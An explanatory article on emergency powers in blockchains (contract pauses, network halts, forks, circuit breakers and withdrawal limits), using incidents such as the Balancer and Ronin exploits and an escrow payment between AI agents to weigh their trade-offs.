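# Smart contract pauses, blockchain halts and forks as precedents for markets of AI agents

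## How smart contracts run and who can stop them

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them according to its code when someone calls it. Its early advocates wanted agreements that would execute automatically and that no bank, court or company could interfere with. After a decade of thefts and bugs, developers and users have built ways to interfere. They pause contracts, freeze accounts, halt whole networks and occasionally rewrite the ledger. Who holds these powers also matters for AI agents, because people have begun to let agents buy and sell on the same ledgers.

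### The parts of the system

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a public bulletin board where people can add messages, which are the transactions, but never remove them. Validators run the computers that check transactions and agree on the next block of them. They earn fees for this, and on many networks they put up a deposit that they can lose by cheating. A transaction reaches finality once the network's rules no longer let validators drop or reorder it. After that, the people who run the network can undo it only by agreeing to follow different rules.

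A smart contract is a program with its own address and balance on the ledger. Ethereum is the best-known blockchain for such programs. *Introduction to smart contracts*, part of its developer documentation, uses the computer scientist Nick Szabo's comparison of a contract to a vending machine, which hands over the snack once it has the money and the selection. Transactions with a contract are irreversible, and by default nobody can delete a contract.

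Most tokens are smart contracts. The contract keeps a list of addresses and their balances, and a payment lowers the sender's balance and raises the recipient's. A stablecoin is a token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, describes several special roles in its contract. One role can pause all transfers, another can bar individual addresses from sending or receiving, and a third can replace the code.

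Moving a token from one blockchain to another requires a bridge. A contract on the first chain locks the token, and a contract on the second issues a matching claim, which the holder can later return to release the original. If the lock fails, the claim loses its backing. A bridged token's name can also be misleading. On the X Layer network, for example, a bridged token labeled USDC.e exists alongside the real USDC, but Circle neither issues nor backs it, according to the company's *USDC contract addresses*.

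A layer-2 network runs transactions cheaply on its own ledger and relies on another chain, usually Ethereum, for settlement. The operator that orders its transactions is called the sequencer. Base, a layer-2 network launched by the American exchange Coinbase, has a single sequencer, according to *Base Chain*, a profile by L2BEAT, a research group that tracks these networks. If the sequencer ignores a user's transaction, the user can force it in through Ethereum, with a delay of up to 12 hours.

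Few of the people who run these systems rely on a single key. A multisig is an account that carries out a transaction only when a set number of its keyholders sign. With a 4-of-7 multisig, the owners can lose three keys and still reach their money, and a thief with three keys can't take it. Changes to Base's contracts on Ethereum require approval from two multisigs. Coinbase controls one, which needs three of six signatures. A security council, a small group with power over upgrades and emergencies, controls the other, which needs eight of eleven. Base counts this as approval by nine of twelve independent parties, made up of the council's eleven signers and Coinbase.

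A smart contract's code "cannot be changed once created", according to Ethereum's beginners' page, also titled *Introduction to smart contracts*. Developers get around this by using two contracts, as USDC does. A proxy contract keeps the address and the money and passes every call to a second contract, which contains the logic. To upgrade, the administrator points the proxy at a new logic contract. Users keep calling the same address and may not notice the change.

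Some projects give such decisions to token holders. In a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), members vote in proportion to the tokens they own, so one large holder can outvote many small ones.

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions. An agent can use a wallet because a wallet is essentially a private key, and validators accept any valid signature, whether a person or a program made it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) lists several toolkits that give agents wallets. One of them, Coinbase's AgentKit, also lets agents deploy their own contracts on the ledger.

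### A payment of 100 dollars

Suppose a buying agent hires a selling agent it has never dealt with to clean a dataset. The buying agent puts 100 dollars of USDC into an escrow contract on Base, and the contract pays the selling agent on delivery. Base is a realistic setting because the analytics firm Chainalysis puts total agent payments there above 138 million, according to *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

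The contract is realistic too. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft Ethereum standard, specifies an escrow for this kind of job. The buyer creates the job, names an evaluator, sets a deadline and deposits the money. The seller submits a reference to the finished work, such as a digital fingerprint of the file. From that point only the evaluator can release the payment or reject the work. The evaluator may be the buyer, a third party, or another contract that checks a proof. If the deadline passes with no decision, anyone can trigger a refund to the buyer. The buyer cannot withdraw the money before then, which protects a seller that has started work. Coinbase and Shopify built a similar contract in 2025. According to *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), it also lets the buyer reclaim the money once the hold expires.

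*The Agent Economy* (2026) makes the usual argument for such contracts, which is that one agent cannot sue another, so the contract takes the place of a judge and the two agents need to trust only its code and the blockchain that runs it. In fact, other parties could also stop or undo this payment.

- The contract's administrator. The reference code for ERC-8183 has no pause switch, but it is upgradeable. Its administrator could install a version that refuses to pay, or one that pays somebody else.
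- The stablecoin issuer. If Circle blacklists the selling agent, the payment fails and the buyer can collect a refund after the deadline. If Circle blacklists the escrow contract's own address, neither payment nor refund can go through, for this job or for any other USDC job in the same contract.
- The bridge operator. If the 100 dollars are a bridged token, the seller may receive it on Base and then find that the operator will not release the original. The official bridge between Base and Ethereum has a switch of this kind: three of twelve keyholders in a Coinbase multisig can pause withdrawals.
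- The sequencer, or on a chain without one, the validators. Base's sequencer could leave out the evaluator's call to release the payment. The evaluator could go through Ethereum, but 12 hours is a long time for software, and the reference code accepts any deadline more than five minutes away. A refund could get in first.
- The community, through a fork. Enough of the people who run a network can adopt new rules under which the payment never happened, as Ethereum's users did in 2016 to undo the theft from an investment fund named The DAO. Nobody would do it for 100 dollars. If a fork did split the ledger, each half would show its own copy of the 100 dollars, and Circle, with one set of reserves, would have to choose which copy to honor.

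Marino and Juels warn that authorities generally cannot freeze accounts or halt and reverse payments on a blockchain, though they treat stablecoins as a partial exception. That exception covers most of the activity of agents that trade in stablecoins.

### Stopping, reversing and reassigning

A freeze, a rollback and a recovery have very different results for the owner of the 100 dollars, though people often use the words almost interchangeably.

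Halting a blockchain leaves all funds where they are. When thieves attacked the BNB Chain bridge in October 2022, the validators halted block production. Balances stayed the same during the halt, and no one could spend anything.

Reversing a blockchain returns its ledger to an earlier state. Rolling Base back to the hour before delivery would put the 100 dollars back in escrow, but it would also erase every unrelated payment made since then. The buyer would still have the cleaned dataset, because a rollback changes only the ledger.

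Reassigning keeps the existing history and adds an entry that gives the money to someone the original code would not have paid. In November 2025, the emergency multisig of StakeWise, a service that issues tokens against staked deposits, destroyed tokens in a thief's wallet and issued new ones to an address under the project's control. This recovered 20.7 million dollars, according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026). When the escrow contract issues a refund after a missed deadline, it is carrying out terms both agents accepted, so the refund is none of these acts.

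Someone who can do one of these things may not be able to do the others. Circle's published code lets the company freeze the selling agent's USDC but not destroy it, because an authorized minter can burn only tokens that it owns. However, Circle's administrator could install new code with wider powers. On the Sui network in May 2025, validators first refused to process transactions from two addresses holding 162 million dollars in stolen funds, and a separate vote then authorized moving the money.

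### Safety and liveness

In computer science, safety means that nothing bad happens, and liveness means that something good eventually does. A stop gains safety but gives up liveness. Allen and colleagues call a ledger safe if every viewer sees the same finalized record, and live if every transaction that users submit is eventually included. In the escrow example, safety would fail if a thief emptied the contract, and liveness would fail if an honest seller waited forever for its 100 dollars.

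A pause puts safety ahead of liveness. A contract that refuses every call can pay neither a thief nor the seller. Liveness requires only that the payment come eventually, so an hour's pause just delays the payment, but a pause that nobody lifts violates liveness. The power to restart therefore matters as much as the power to stop. *Stage 1 requirements update*, a post on L2BEAT's forum, considers a pause that only a majority of a security council can lift. A minority large enough to block that majority could lock users' money permanently. The post describes two remedies. The layer-2 network Scroll lets a minority of its council lift a pause, and other designs make the pause expire automatically. On Base, a withdrawal pause expires after about three months unless the council and Coinbase extend it.

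A pause that spans the deadline can disrupt this exchange. Suppose the selling agent delivers on time and the evaluator approves, but Circle has paused all USDC transfers because of a bug. The pause lasts from an hour before the deadline to an hour after it, so the release fails. When transfers resume, the evaluator can still release the payment, but anyone can also trigger the refund. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payment infrastructure for agents, tested the ERC-8183 escrow on a local test chain and found that payment stays possible after the deadline until somebody triggers the refund. Whichever transaction is processed first determines who gets the 100 dollars, and the sequencer sets the order.

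The same survey tested two stricter evaluators that do not act after the deadline. In twelve late cases for each, no seller was paid. With one of these evaluators in place, Circle's two-hour pause would have cost an honest seller the whole fee, although nobody had stolen from the escrow or meant to interfere with it. Clocks outside the ledger add to the problem. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* points out that if an escrow hold and a merchant's own reservation stop matching, the merchant may release the stock while the buyer's money is still locked, or keep holding the stock after the money has been returned. A pause could easily cause such a mismatch.

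### Scope and authority

Elem and Talmon classify emergency powers by how much a power affects, which they call scope, and by who can trigger it. They divide scope into five levels. The table shows how these levels apply to the escrow example and to real cases from their paper.

| Scope | In the escrow example | A real case |
|---|---|---|
| Network: every application on a chain | Base stops producing blocks | BNB Chain's halt, October 2022 |
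| Asset: one token, wherever it is | Circle pauses USDC | The board of Gnosis Chain's bridge stopped outflows of several major tokens, November 2025 |
| Protocol: one application | The administrator shuts the escrow contract | Cork Protocol paused its remaining markets after a theft, May 2025 |
| Module: one function of an application | The escrow takes no new jobs but still pays for old ones | The lending project Fei/Rari switched off borrowing of one stablecoin, April 2022 |
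| Account: particular addresses | Circle blacklists the selling agent | The Flow network restricted 1,060 addresses, December 2025 |

A narrower power disturbs fewer bystanders, but whoever uses it needs better evidence about where the trouble is.

Authority to intervene has three levels. At the first, a fixed group of keyholders can act. For example, the core team of Liqwid, a lending application, holds a "kill switch" that needs a single signature. At the second, a delegated body acts under a mandate from others. The guardians of Aave, another lending application, have a multisig that can pause markets for a limited time. At the third, token holders or validators at large decide by a governance vote, as in the Sui vote, where 90.9 percent of stake was in favor. A few keyholders can move quickly, but their users have to trust them. A vote may come too late to stop anything, though it is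 easier to defend afterwards.

Keeping the two questions apart helps in real disputes. When the exchange Bybit listed VeChain among the blockchains with hidden freezing powers, VeChain objected that its blocklist came from a community vote in December 2019 and that no administrator could use it alone. Both sides agreed that addresses could be blocked but disagreed about who had the authority to block them.

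Some cases don't fit Elem and Talmon's categories cleanly. They list Circle's blacklist under both asset and account. They put BNB Chain's halt under fixed keyholders, although its validators had to coordinate, but put another case of validator coordination, after the 2021 theft from Poly Network, under delegated bodies. Their grid also doesn't distinguish between types of action, so StakeWise's reassignment of tokens shares a cell with Flow's restriction of addresses, even though the two affect token holders differently. Base's upgrade power fits two columns because upgrades need approval from both a delegated council and the holders of a fixed set of Coinbase keys, and either group can block them.

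## Pause functions inside contracts

The escrow contract that holds the 100 dollars has no pause switch, but a developer could add one in a few lines. A pause needs a stored value that is either true or false, a check at the start of each function that should stop, and a rule about who may change the value. Here is a simplified lending contract in Solidity, the main programming language for Ethereum contracts:

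```
bool paused;

modifier whenNotPaused() {
    require(!paused);
    _;
}

function pause() external {
    require(hasRole(PAUSER_ROLE, msg.sender));
    paused = true;
}

function borrow(uint amount) external whenNotPaused { ... }
function repay(uint amount) external { ... }
```

Solidity runs the `whenNotPaused` check before the body of any function with that label. If somebody calls `borrow` during a pause, the check fails and the transaction reverts, so the ledger doesn't change except for the fee. The `repay` function doesn't have this check and keeps working. Only an account with the pauser role can set the pause flag, and a matching function, omitted here, clears it.

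Most developers take this code from a library. The best-known version comes from OpenZeppelin, a security company, whose *Pausable* describes it as a single boolean plus a guard. OpenZeppelin warns that a function becomes pausable only once the developer attaches the guard to it, so importing the library protects nothing by itself. The important decision is which functions get the guard. Halborn's *How to pause a smart contract*, a tutorial from another security firm, includes a sample contract with the guard on the function for withdrawing all the money, so pausing that contract locks the money in.

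### Who can pause and who can resume

A pause has to be fast, which is a reason to let one person trigger it. In *Should pause actions on a smart contract only require a single signature?*, a discussion on OpenZeppelin's forum, a developer objects that a pause can also do harm, because it at least denies service to everyone, and a clever adversary could time it to hurt a particular user. Another participant suggests letting any one keyholder pause but requiring two to resume. When OpenZeppelin (2021) polled its community, one signature came out slightly ahead, but the company advised requiring more than one whenever the team can respond quickly enough.

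A team can pause a contract quickly without sharing a key. Crosschain Risk Framework's *Access control*, part of a guide to bridge security, recommends separate roles for separate tasks, but notes that this brings no benefit while one account holds them all. It describes giving each member of the support staff their own account with the pauser role. The ledger then shows who paused the contract, and if somebody leaves, the team can disable only that person's account. For projects that several organizations run together, the guide recommends a multisig.

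Thresholds can also differ by action. A guide to security councils co-written by Lewellen for OpenZeppelin suggests a simple majority for a pause and a higher threshold for an upgrade. This makes sense because a mistaken pause interrupts service for some hours, while a malicious upgrade can take all of users' funds. Euler, a lending application, had no emergency pause when it lost 197 million dollars in March 2023, and it recovered funds only by negotiating with the attacker. Euler's *Pause and upgrade* says that guardians can now pause, but upgrades must wait out a compulsory delay, when designated accounts can veto them.

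Some guardians can pause but not resume. On the second version of Compound, one of the oldest lending applications, token holders appoint a multisig as pause guardian. It can stop users from supplying assets, borrowing, transferring deposits and liquidating loans, but only a governance vote can resume these activities. The guardian can never block repayments or withdrawals, so a thief with its keys could stop these activities but could not take the money or lock it up. The drawback is that reversing a mistaken pause also requires a vote, which takes about a week. Base offers token issuers a more flexible version, with separate roles for pausing and resuming, and lets them pause individual features such as transfers.

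Aave's emergency administrators have a broader pause power, which they can apply to a single asset's market or the whole pool of markets. Pausing a market stops deposits, loans, repayments, withdrawals and liquidations. Aave also has a milder setting that stops only new deposits and loans, for an asset that looks risky but isn't under attack. Curve, an exchange for tokens of similar value, gives its emergency committee narrower powers. According to Elem and Talmon, the committee can stop reward payments and pause a reserve that supports Curve's stablecoin, but it cannot freeze deposits or withdrawals.

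Lido, which stakes ether on behalf of its users, limits how often the power to pause contracts can be used. According to Lido's *GateSeal*, a vote to pause a critical contract, such as the one that handles withdrawals, may take several days. A GateSeal is a small contract that lets a designated account pause the critical contract immediately. The pause has a fixed maximum length, and the GateSeal works only once and expires after a set period if nobody triggers it. Token holders use the pause to investigate and vote on a repair.

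### What a pause cannot do

A pause affects only calls that come after it, so in practice it mostly prevents later thefts. If a thief's transaction has already settled, pausing the contract doesn't return the money. Nobody can pause a contract halfway through a transaction, because Ethereum finishes executing each transaction before it starts the next. An attack that fits into one transaction has therefore succeeded or failed by the time a guardian sees it in a block. A guardian who spots the attack before it enters a block can try to get the pause in first, but has little time because Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds.

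A pause can also harm honest users, and loans are the clearest case. Suppose a borrower has posted collateral worth 150 dollars and owes 100. The contract lets debt reach 80 percent of the collateral's value, so the limit is 120. If the debt exceeds the limit, anyone may liquidate the loan, which means repaying some of the debt and taking collateral worth slightly more in return. (Real lenders often set the liquidation point a little above the borrowing limit. The example uses one number for both.)

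Now the guardians pause the contract, which blocks repayments and new collateral. During the pause, the collateral's price falls by 20 percent. The collateral is now worth 120 dollars and the limit has dropped to 96, but the debt is still 100. Normally the borrower could fix this by repaying 4 dollars or adding 5 dollars of collateral, but the pause prevents both. When it ends, liquidation bots race to send the first transaction. If the rules let a liquidator repay half the debt for a 5 percent bonus, a bot pays 50 dollars and takes 52.50 in collateral, leaving the borrower 2.50 worse off.

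Leaving repayments open, as Compound does, avoids the problem, but it isn't always safe, because the bug may be in the repayment function or in the token that borrowers use to repay. If repayments have to be paused too, the contract can follow the pause with a grace period, during which it accepts repayments and collateral but doesn't allow liquidations. On Aave, whoever lifts a pause on a reserve can set a grace period of up to four hours, which is long enough for borrowers who are watching their loans, though others could sleep through it.

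Grace periods shift risk from borrowers to lenders. At reopening, the collateral of 120 still covers the debt of 100. If the price falls another 17 percent before liquidations resume, the collateral is worth less than the debt, and a borrower with no other reason to repay can default and leave the lenders with the loss. A long grace period therefore costs lenders little when the collateral's price is steady but a lot in a crash, which is also when borrowers need it most.

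### The Balancer exploit of November 2025

Balancer is an exchange that runs as a set of contracts. Depositors put tokens into pools, and a formula sets the prices at which traders swap them. In Balancer's second version, V2, a single contract called the Vault holds every pool's tokens. Balancer's *Emergency Pause* records a promise that the team could pause the Vault only during its first three months, after which V2 "becomes unstoppable". Depositors could withdraw even during a pause. At first only a multisig could trigger a pause, but people worried that its signers might be too slow, so a handful of insiders in different time zones also got control of an account that could only pause the Vault.

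Later pools could be paused only during the first six months after Balancer deployed their factory, the contract that creates pools of a given type. Nobody could ever pause a pool that a user created after that period.

This caused trouble in 2023, when an outside researcher reported a rounding bug that endangered about 20 percent of the roughly 1 billion dollars in Balancer. According to the *Balancer Rounding Error Bugfix Review* by Immunefi, the platform that handled the report, users withdrew the vast majority of the funds at risk within 48 hours. Attackers took some of the rest. *Payload PR*, a Balancer governance proposal from April 2024, says that the ability to pause every affected pool would have prevented all the losses. The proposal gave an emergency multisig the power, for four years, to pause the new version 6 "composable stable pools". It also planned to close the version 5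 factory, whose six-month pause window had run out. No vote could extend the window for existing version 5 pools, because their code fixed when it ended.

Composable stable pools hold tokens of nearly equal value, such as ether and tokens that represent staked ether. To compare them, the code multiplies each amount by a scaling factor and drops any fraction. The loss is negligible for large amounts but can be significant for tiny ones. If the code multiplies 9 units by 1.1, it records 9 instead of 9.9, an error of about 9 percent. On November 3, 2025, an attacker used tiny amounts to accumulate these errors. Check Point Research's *How an attacker drained 128M from Balancer through rounding error exploitation* found that the attacker made more than 65 small swaps in the single transaction that deployed the attacker's contract. The swaps lowered the price of the pool's own shares, and the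 attacker profited from the difference. BlockSec, a security firm, adds that the attacker collected the profit in a separate transaction to evade detection, and that copycats repeated the attack on other chains within minutes.

The first alert came at 07:46 UTC. Balancer had connected its emergency controls to Hypernative, a monitoring company. In January, Hypernative (2025) had asked for authority to pause these pools directly, without waiting for Balancer's signers. Rekt, a site that chronicles crypto thefts, reports in *Balancer* that Hypernative's controls had triggered on every affected network within 20 minutes, and that a minute later every version 6 pool that Balancer could pause had stopped trading. The team also closed the version 6 factory and switched on recovery mode, which lets depositors easily withdraw their share of a paused pool. Crypto.com and Ether.fi, two large depositors,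 withdrew their money this way.

The version 5 pools had the same flaw, and nobody could pause them. Balancer acknowledged in a preliminary report, covered by SecurityWeek, that these pools took most of the damage. Defenders could only exploit the bug themselves before the thieves did. According to Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, outsiders rescued 3.86 million dollars, more than two thirds of it through one anonymous person on the Polygon network. An agreement that Balancer had adopted before the attack let such rescuers claim 10 percent as a bounty. Balancer and the security firm Certora rescued another 4.1 million from older pools that thieves had not yet reached. For those pools, the proposal uses Ethereum blocks from about nine days after the attack to establish who owned what, which suggests that the money stayed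 exposed for much of that time.

Balancer's final post-mortem, as reported in AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*, gives the following figures:

| Item | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Total in the exploit | 121.1 |
| Protected or recovered | 45.7 |
| – of which protected by pausing version 6 pools | 19.3 |
| Still with the attackers | 75.4 |

AMBCrypto describes the whole 121.1 million as stolen. That can't be quite right, because the subtraction only works if the total includes the 19.3 million in paused pools. Elem and Talmon cite the same post-mortem for a theft of 94.8 million. Much of the recovered money came from StakeWise, which took back its own tokens. Gnosis Chain, one of the affected networks, later changed its rules to recover funds.

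The two sets of pools had the same bug but only one had a working pause, so comparing them is close to an experiment. Elem and Talmon conclude that the exploit succeeded in the version 5 pools because they could no longer be paused. This overstates the case a little. The pause came about 20 minutes after the first alert, too late to save any pool that the attacker had already emptied. The pause also saved at most the 19.3 million, because the attackers might not have drained every version 6 pool. Still, a working pause would have protected the pools that thieves reached later and made the race to rescue the remaining money unnecessary.

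In September 2026, the chief executive of Balancer Labs proposed a phased closure after efforts to restore profitability had failed (Harrison, 2026, *DeFi stalwart Balancer mulls shutdown after $130M hack*).

### Should the power to pause expire?

One argument for making a pause power expire is that a permanent one would always be a target. *Payload PR* describes the risk that someone could coerce Balancer's governance or multisig into pausing the pools and revoking everyone else's right to resume them. Under the version 6 rules, a pool that is still paused when the window closes in February 2028 stays paused for up to 180 more days and then reopens permanently. A coerced pause early in the window could therefore have stopped trading for more than four years. Another argument is that if a pool has held millions for two years without incident, its code is probably sound.

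The version 5 pools are a strong counterexample to that idea. Balancer deployed their factory in July 2023, and attackers found the fatal bug more than two years later. A coerced pause would also have done much less harm than the expired window did, since it would have interrupted trading but let depositors withdraw, while the expiry left them with no protection. Letting the window expire after six months was a bad trade-off for a contract like Balancer's, which keeps withdrawals open during a pause. It may be a reasonable one where a pause also blocks withdrawals, because a coerced pause would then lock up everyone's money.

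Elem and Talmon propose two alternatives. Under a conditional sunset, the pause power ends only after security milestones, such as a formal proof that the code is correct or a long bug bounty without critical findings. It isn't clear that this would have saved the version 5 pools, because a bug can stay hidden for two years and a quiet bounty period is therefore weak evidence of safety. The related rounding bug of 2023 should have restarted any such period, though. Their other proposal, a mandate that lapses unless voters renew it, seems better suited to this case. Token holders could have kept the power for as long as the pools held large sums, provided somebody remembered to hold the vote.

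The Balancer case is an argument against ending the power to pause, but not against limiting how long each pause lasts. A blackmailer gains little by coercing a guardian who can stop a contract for only a week and then needs a vote to extend the pause. Lido's GateSeal has this kind of limit and can be used only once, so a guardian cannot string short pauses together.

Balancer has largely abandoned early expiry. Version 3 (V3), which the exploit did not affect, has a four-year window for pausing the Vault. Individual pools can have windows that end as late as 2106, the limit of a 32-bit timestamp, according to Balancer's *Vault Constants (defined in code)*. More of the protection now comes from limits on what a pause can do. Any account can switch on recovery mode in a paused V3 pool, so whoever pauses it cannot trap depositors' funds, according to Balancer's *Vault API*. After the exploit,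 Hypernative asked for the power to pause V3 pools too and, in the worst case, whole vaults.

### MakerDAO's emergency shutdown

MakerDAO, which now operates as Sky, issues a stablecoin called dai against loans like the one in the example. It built a much more drastic switch, the Emergency Shutdown Module, which ended those loans instead of suspending them. A shutdown could not be reversed. Holders of MKR, the project's voting token, could trigger one without an ordinary vote by depositing enough MKR, initially 50,000, which the contract then destroyed.

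A pause leaves both sides of a loan in place, but a shutdown released the borrower from the debt and left every dai holder owning volatile assets. The shutdown valued the collateral at its price at that moment. The borrower with 150 dollars of collateral and 100 dai of debt could take back 50 dollars' worth, and the rest went to dai holders. They received a fixed quantity of collateral, so if its price then fell by 20 percent, 100 dai brought in only 80 dollars.

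Sky has since retired the module. Elem and Talmon attribute this to the risk that someone would trigger it maliciously and to the immense cost of unwinding the system. Anyone who stood to gain more from the collapse of dai than the deposit was worth had a reason to trigger it. A shutdown would also have reached far beyond MakerDAO, because other applications held dai. For example, an escrow contract that had promised a seller 100 dai would have delivered a claim on somebody else's collateral. Elem and Talmon found no major application that had carried out a full shutdown by vote in a crisis. When USDC briefly fell below a dollar in March 2023, MakerDAO used an emergency vote to restrict the one module that exchanged USDC for dai, rather than trigger the shutdown.

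## Automatic circuit breakers and withdrawal limits

The pause at Balancer came about 20 minutes after the first alert. A circuit breaker doesn't wait for an alert. It is a rule that stops, slows or rejects activity automatically when that activity crosses a set limit. The name alone is a poor guide. Lido has a contract called CircuitBreaker, but a committee trips it by hand, so it is really a pause. (The committee must also send a regular "heartbeat" transaction or it loses the power.)

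Circuit breakers differ in what they do when withdrawals reach the limit. Some delay the transfer, moving the tokens from the pool to a holding contract while people investigate. Others reject the transfer, which leaves the tokens in the pool and still lets smaller withdrawals through. The strictest ones pause the whole contract, so even a user who wants to withdraw 10 dollars has to wait until the pause ends.

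### Limits on outflows

The best-known design is ERC-7265, which Meir Bank and Philippe Dumonet proposed as an Ethereum standard in 2023. It works in four steps:

1. The developers set a threshold and a time window for each token.
2. When a user withdraws, the application sends the tokens to the breaker contract instead of directly to the user.
3. The breaker adds the amount to a running total of recent flows and compares the total with the threshold.
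4. Below the threshold, the breaker forwards the tokens in the same transaction. Above it, the breaker holds them for a set period or reverts the transaction, whichever the developers chose.

The threshold is a percentage of the pool. QuillAudits' *Defusing DeFi Hacks* explains that somebody would have to raise a fixed threshold as the pool grew, and could forget or choose the wrong number.

ERC-7265 seems to have stalled as a standard. The official list of Ethereum Improvement Proposals from June 2026 does not include it among the drafts. A version for the Starknet network, *[SNIP] Circuit Breakers*, describes its code as unfinished. The idea is in use elsewhere, though. Blockworks' *DeFi ‘circuit breaker’ could drastically reduce hacks and thefts* reports that Bank took it from Umee, a lending application that already limited withdrawals. Developers of other applications have written their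 own limits.

Suppose a pool holds 100 million dollars and limits withdrawals to 10 million a day. Without the limit, a thief who found a bug could empty the pool in one transaction. The limit holds the thief to 10 million on the first day, which gives the team a day to notice, pause the pool and fix the bug before the thief can take more. If nobody notices, the thief can still empty the pool in ten days.

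The same rule stops honest users, because the code sees only amounts. If holders of 15 percent of the pool decide to leave on the same day, the first 10 million goes out and the last 5 million has to wait. Changing the limit reduces one problem and makes the other worse:

| Daily limit | Most a thief can take on the first day | When the last of 15 million in honest withdrawals gets out | When the last of 30 million gets out |
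|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 5 million | Day 3 | Day 6 |
| 10 million | 10 million | Day 2 | Day 3 |
| 25 million | 25 million | Day 1 | Day 2 |

Bank and Dumonet studied how people normally use these applications and found that sudden outflows above 25 percent rarely happen except during a hack. A limit at that level would therefore seldom stop honest users, but a thief could still take a quarter of the pool. A much lower limit makes sense for long-term savings, because a few days' wait harms a depositor far less than a theft would. But a low limit could harm a borrower who needs money today to avoid liquidation more than it protects them.

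### Objections to outflow limits

Gonçalo, a co-founder of the auditing team Consensys Diligence, sets out the main objections to circuit breakers in *(Breaking) Circuits on Ethereum*. For more than seven years, he and his colleagues had reported as a vulnerability anything that could stop a contract from running, which a circuit breaker does by design. One large user can also trip a circuit breaker with a legitimate withdrawal.

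An attacker could deliberately use up the day's allowance for everyone else by depositing 10 million dollars in the example pool and withdrawing it later. The attack costs little more than fees, because the attacker gets the 10 million back.

Gonçalo accepts that ERC-7265's design reduces this problem. The breaker gives credit for new deposits, so a user who deposits $10 million and soon withdraws it doesn't use up any of the withdrawal allowance. But the credit fades over time, so an attacker can wait before withdrawing. Making it fade more slowly makes the attack more expensive but exposes recent deposits to theft. If $30 million arrives in the morning and still counts as credit in the afternoon, a thief can take $40 million instead of $10 million. Gonçalo would prefer a very slow fade but admits that it would defeat the purpose of the breaker.

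The harm from a false trip depends on what the breaker does next. If it rejects only withdrawals over the limit, the attacker has to tie up 10 million dollars repeatedly to stop others from withdrawing, but if it pauses everything until a committee meets, one withdrawal is enough. This is a good reason to avoid breakers that pause the whole contract, or at least to make the pause expire quickly.

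A limit can also cause the rush it is supposed to contain. If a pool pays out only the first 10 million each day, anyone who expects others to leave wants to withdraw before them, whereas users have little reason to hurry if the pool can pay everyone at once. After a rumor, users can use up the day's allowance within minutes. Large holders suffer most, because somebody with 30 million in the example pool needs at least three days to withdraw it all. Gonçalo expects a claim on a limited pool to trade below a claim on an unlimited one for this reason. A pool could remove the advantage of being first by collecting each day's requests and paying everyone the same fraction of what they requested, but then even small withdrawals would no longer be immediate.

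The last objection is that a breaker can disrupt other contracts. Many transactions chain several applications together, for example by withdrawing from a pool, swapping the tokens and repaying a loan, and either every step succeeds or none does. If the pool's breaker rejects the withdrawal, the whole transaction reverts. The user loses only the fee but cannot repay the loan that way. A delay is harder to handle because the withdrawal appears to succeed while the tokens sit in the holding contract. The next step then tries to spend tokens that haven't arrived, and a badly written contract might credit the user for them. Rejection is therefore safer for pools that other programs rely on, although a delay is better for a person willing to wait.

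Gonçalo suggests deploying two versions of an application, one with a breaker and one without, and letting users choose. Traders would move money between them when prices diverged. This seems reasonable for exchanges, but the version without a breaker would still lose everything in a hack.

### Limits on bridges

A bridge holds a lot of money in one contract and pays out in response to messages from another chain, so a single forged message can cause a large loss. A rate limit reduces the potential loss by giving each token an allowance. The contract subtracts every transfer from the allowance and refills it at a steady rate up to a maximum. With a maximum of 10 million dollars and a refill of 10 million a day, a thief who starts when the allowance is full can take 10 million immediately and almost 10 million more over the next 24 hours.

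A simpler rule caps the size of each transfer. The bridge between Ethereum and Ronin, a blockchain for games, had such a cap when it was attacked in August 2024.

The developers had just updated the bridge, but the update left the variable for the operators' total voting weight at zero, which let withdrawals through without proper approval. According to Three Sigma, a security firm, the first of two attack transactions came 48 minutes after the update.

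The attackers of the Ronin bridge turned out to be white hats, hackers who look for flaws to report them. They withdrew about 4,000 ether and 2 million USDC, together worth 12 million dollars. This was the most that a single transaction could withdraw, according to HKCERT's *Smiley face hacker*. Rekt's *Ronin Network* reports that the bridge held more than 850 million dollars and that the team paused it 40 minutes after the first suspicious transaction. The white hats returned the money and Ronin promised them 500,000 dollars, according to The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024).

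The cap worked, but partly because the attackers were friendly. A cap on each transaction does not by itself prevent repeated withdrawals. At 12 million dollars each, about 70 more would have emptied the bridge, and Ethereum adds some 200 blocks in 40 minutes, enough to include them all.

An earlier theft from the same bridge shows why a limit over time is better than a cap per transaction. In March 2022, a thief with five validators' keys took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, together worth more than 600 million dollars. Elem and Talmon note that nobody detected the theft for six days. With a cap of 4,000 ether per transaction, the thief could still have taken the ether in 44 transactions, well within the six days. A limit of 12 million dollars a day would have held the loss to roughly 72 million, provided the stolen keys did not also allow the thief to raise the limit.

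### Bounds and delays on prices

Lending contracts and derivatives exchanges rely on an oracle, a service that reports market prices to the blockchain. An attacker who can push up the price of a thinly traded token can borrow against its inflated value and never repay.

One defense is to limit how fast the price that a contract uses can change. Suppose a token trades at 10 dollars, an attacker drives it to 30, and the contract accepts a change of at most 10 percent an hour. After one hour the contract values the token at 11 dollars, and it takes 12 hours to reach 30. The attacker has to keep buying all that time to hold the price up, which is expensive. A contract can also use prices that are, say, an hour old. A brief spike still reaches the contract, but guardians have an hour to see it coming and block it.

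Both defenses backfire when a price change is real. If the token falls from 10 dollars to 5 within an hour, the bounded contract still values it at 9. At a borrowing limit of 80 percent, anyone can buy a token for 5 dollars, borrow 7.20 against it and gain 2.20 by never repaying the loan. A contract with delayed prices has the same weakness until the new price arrives. The contracts could fix this by suspending new loans when the reported price and their own price differ by too much, but they would then also refuse honest borrowers in a volatile market.

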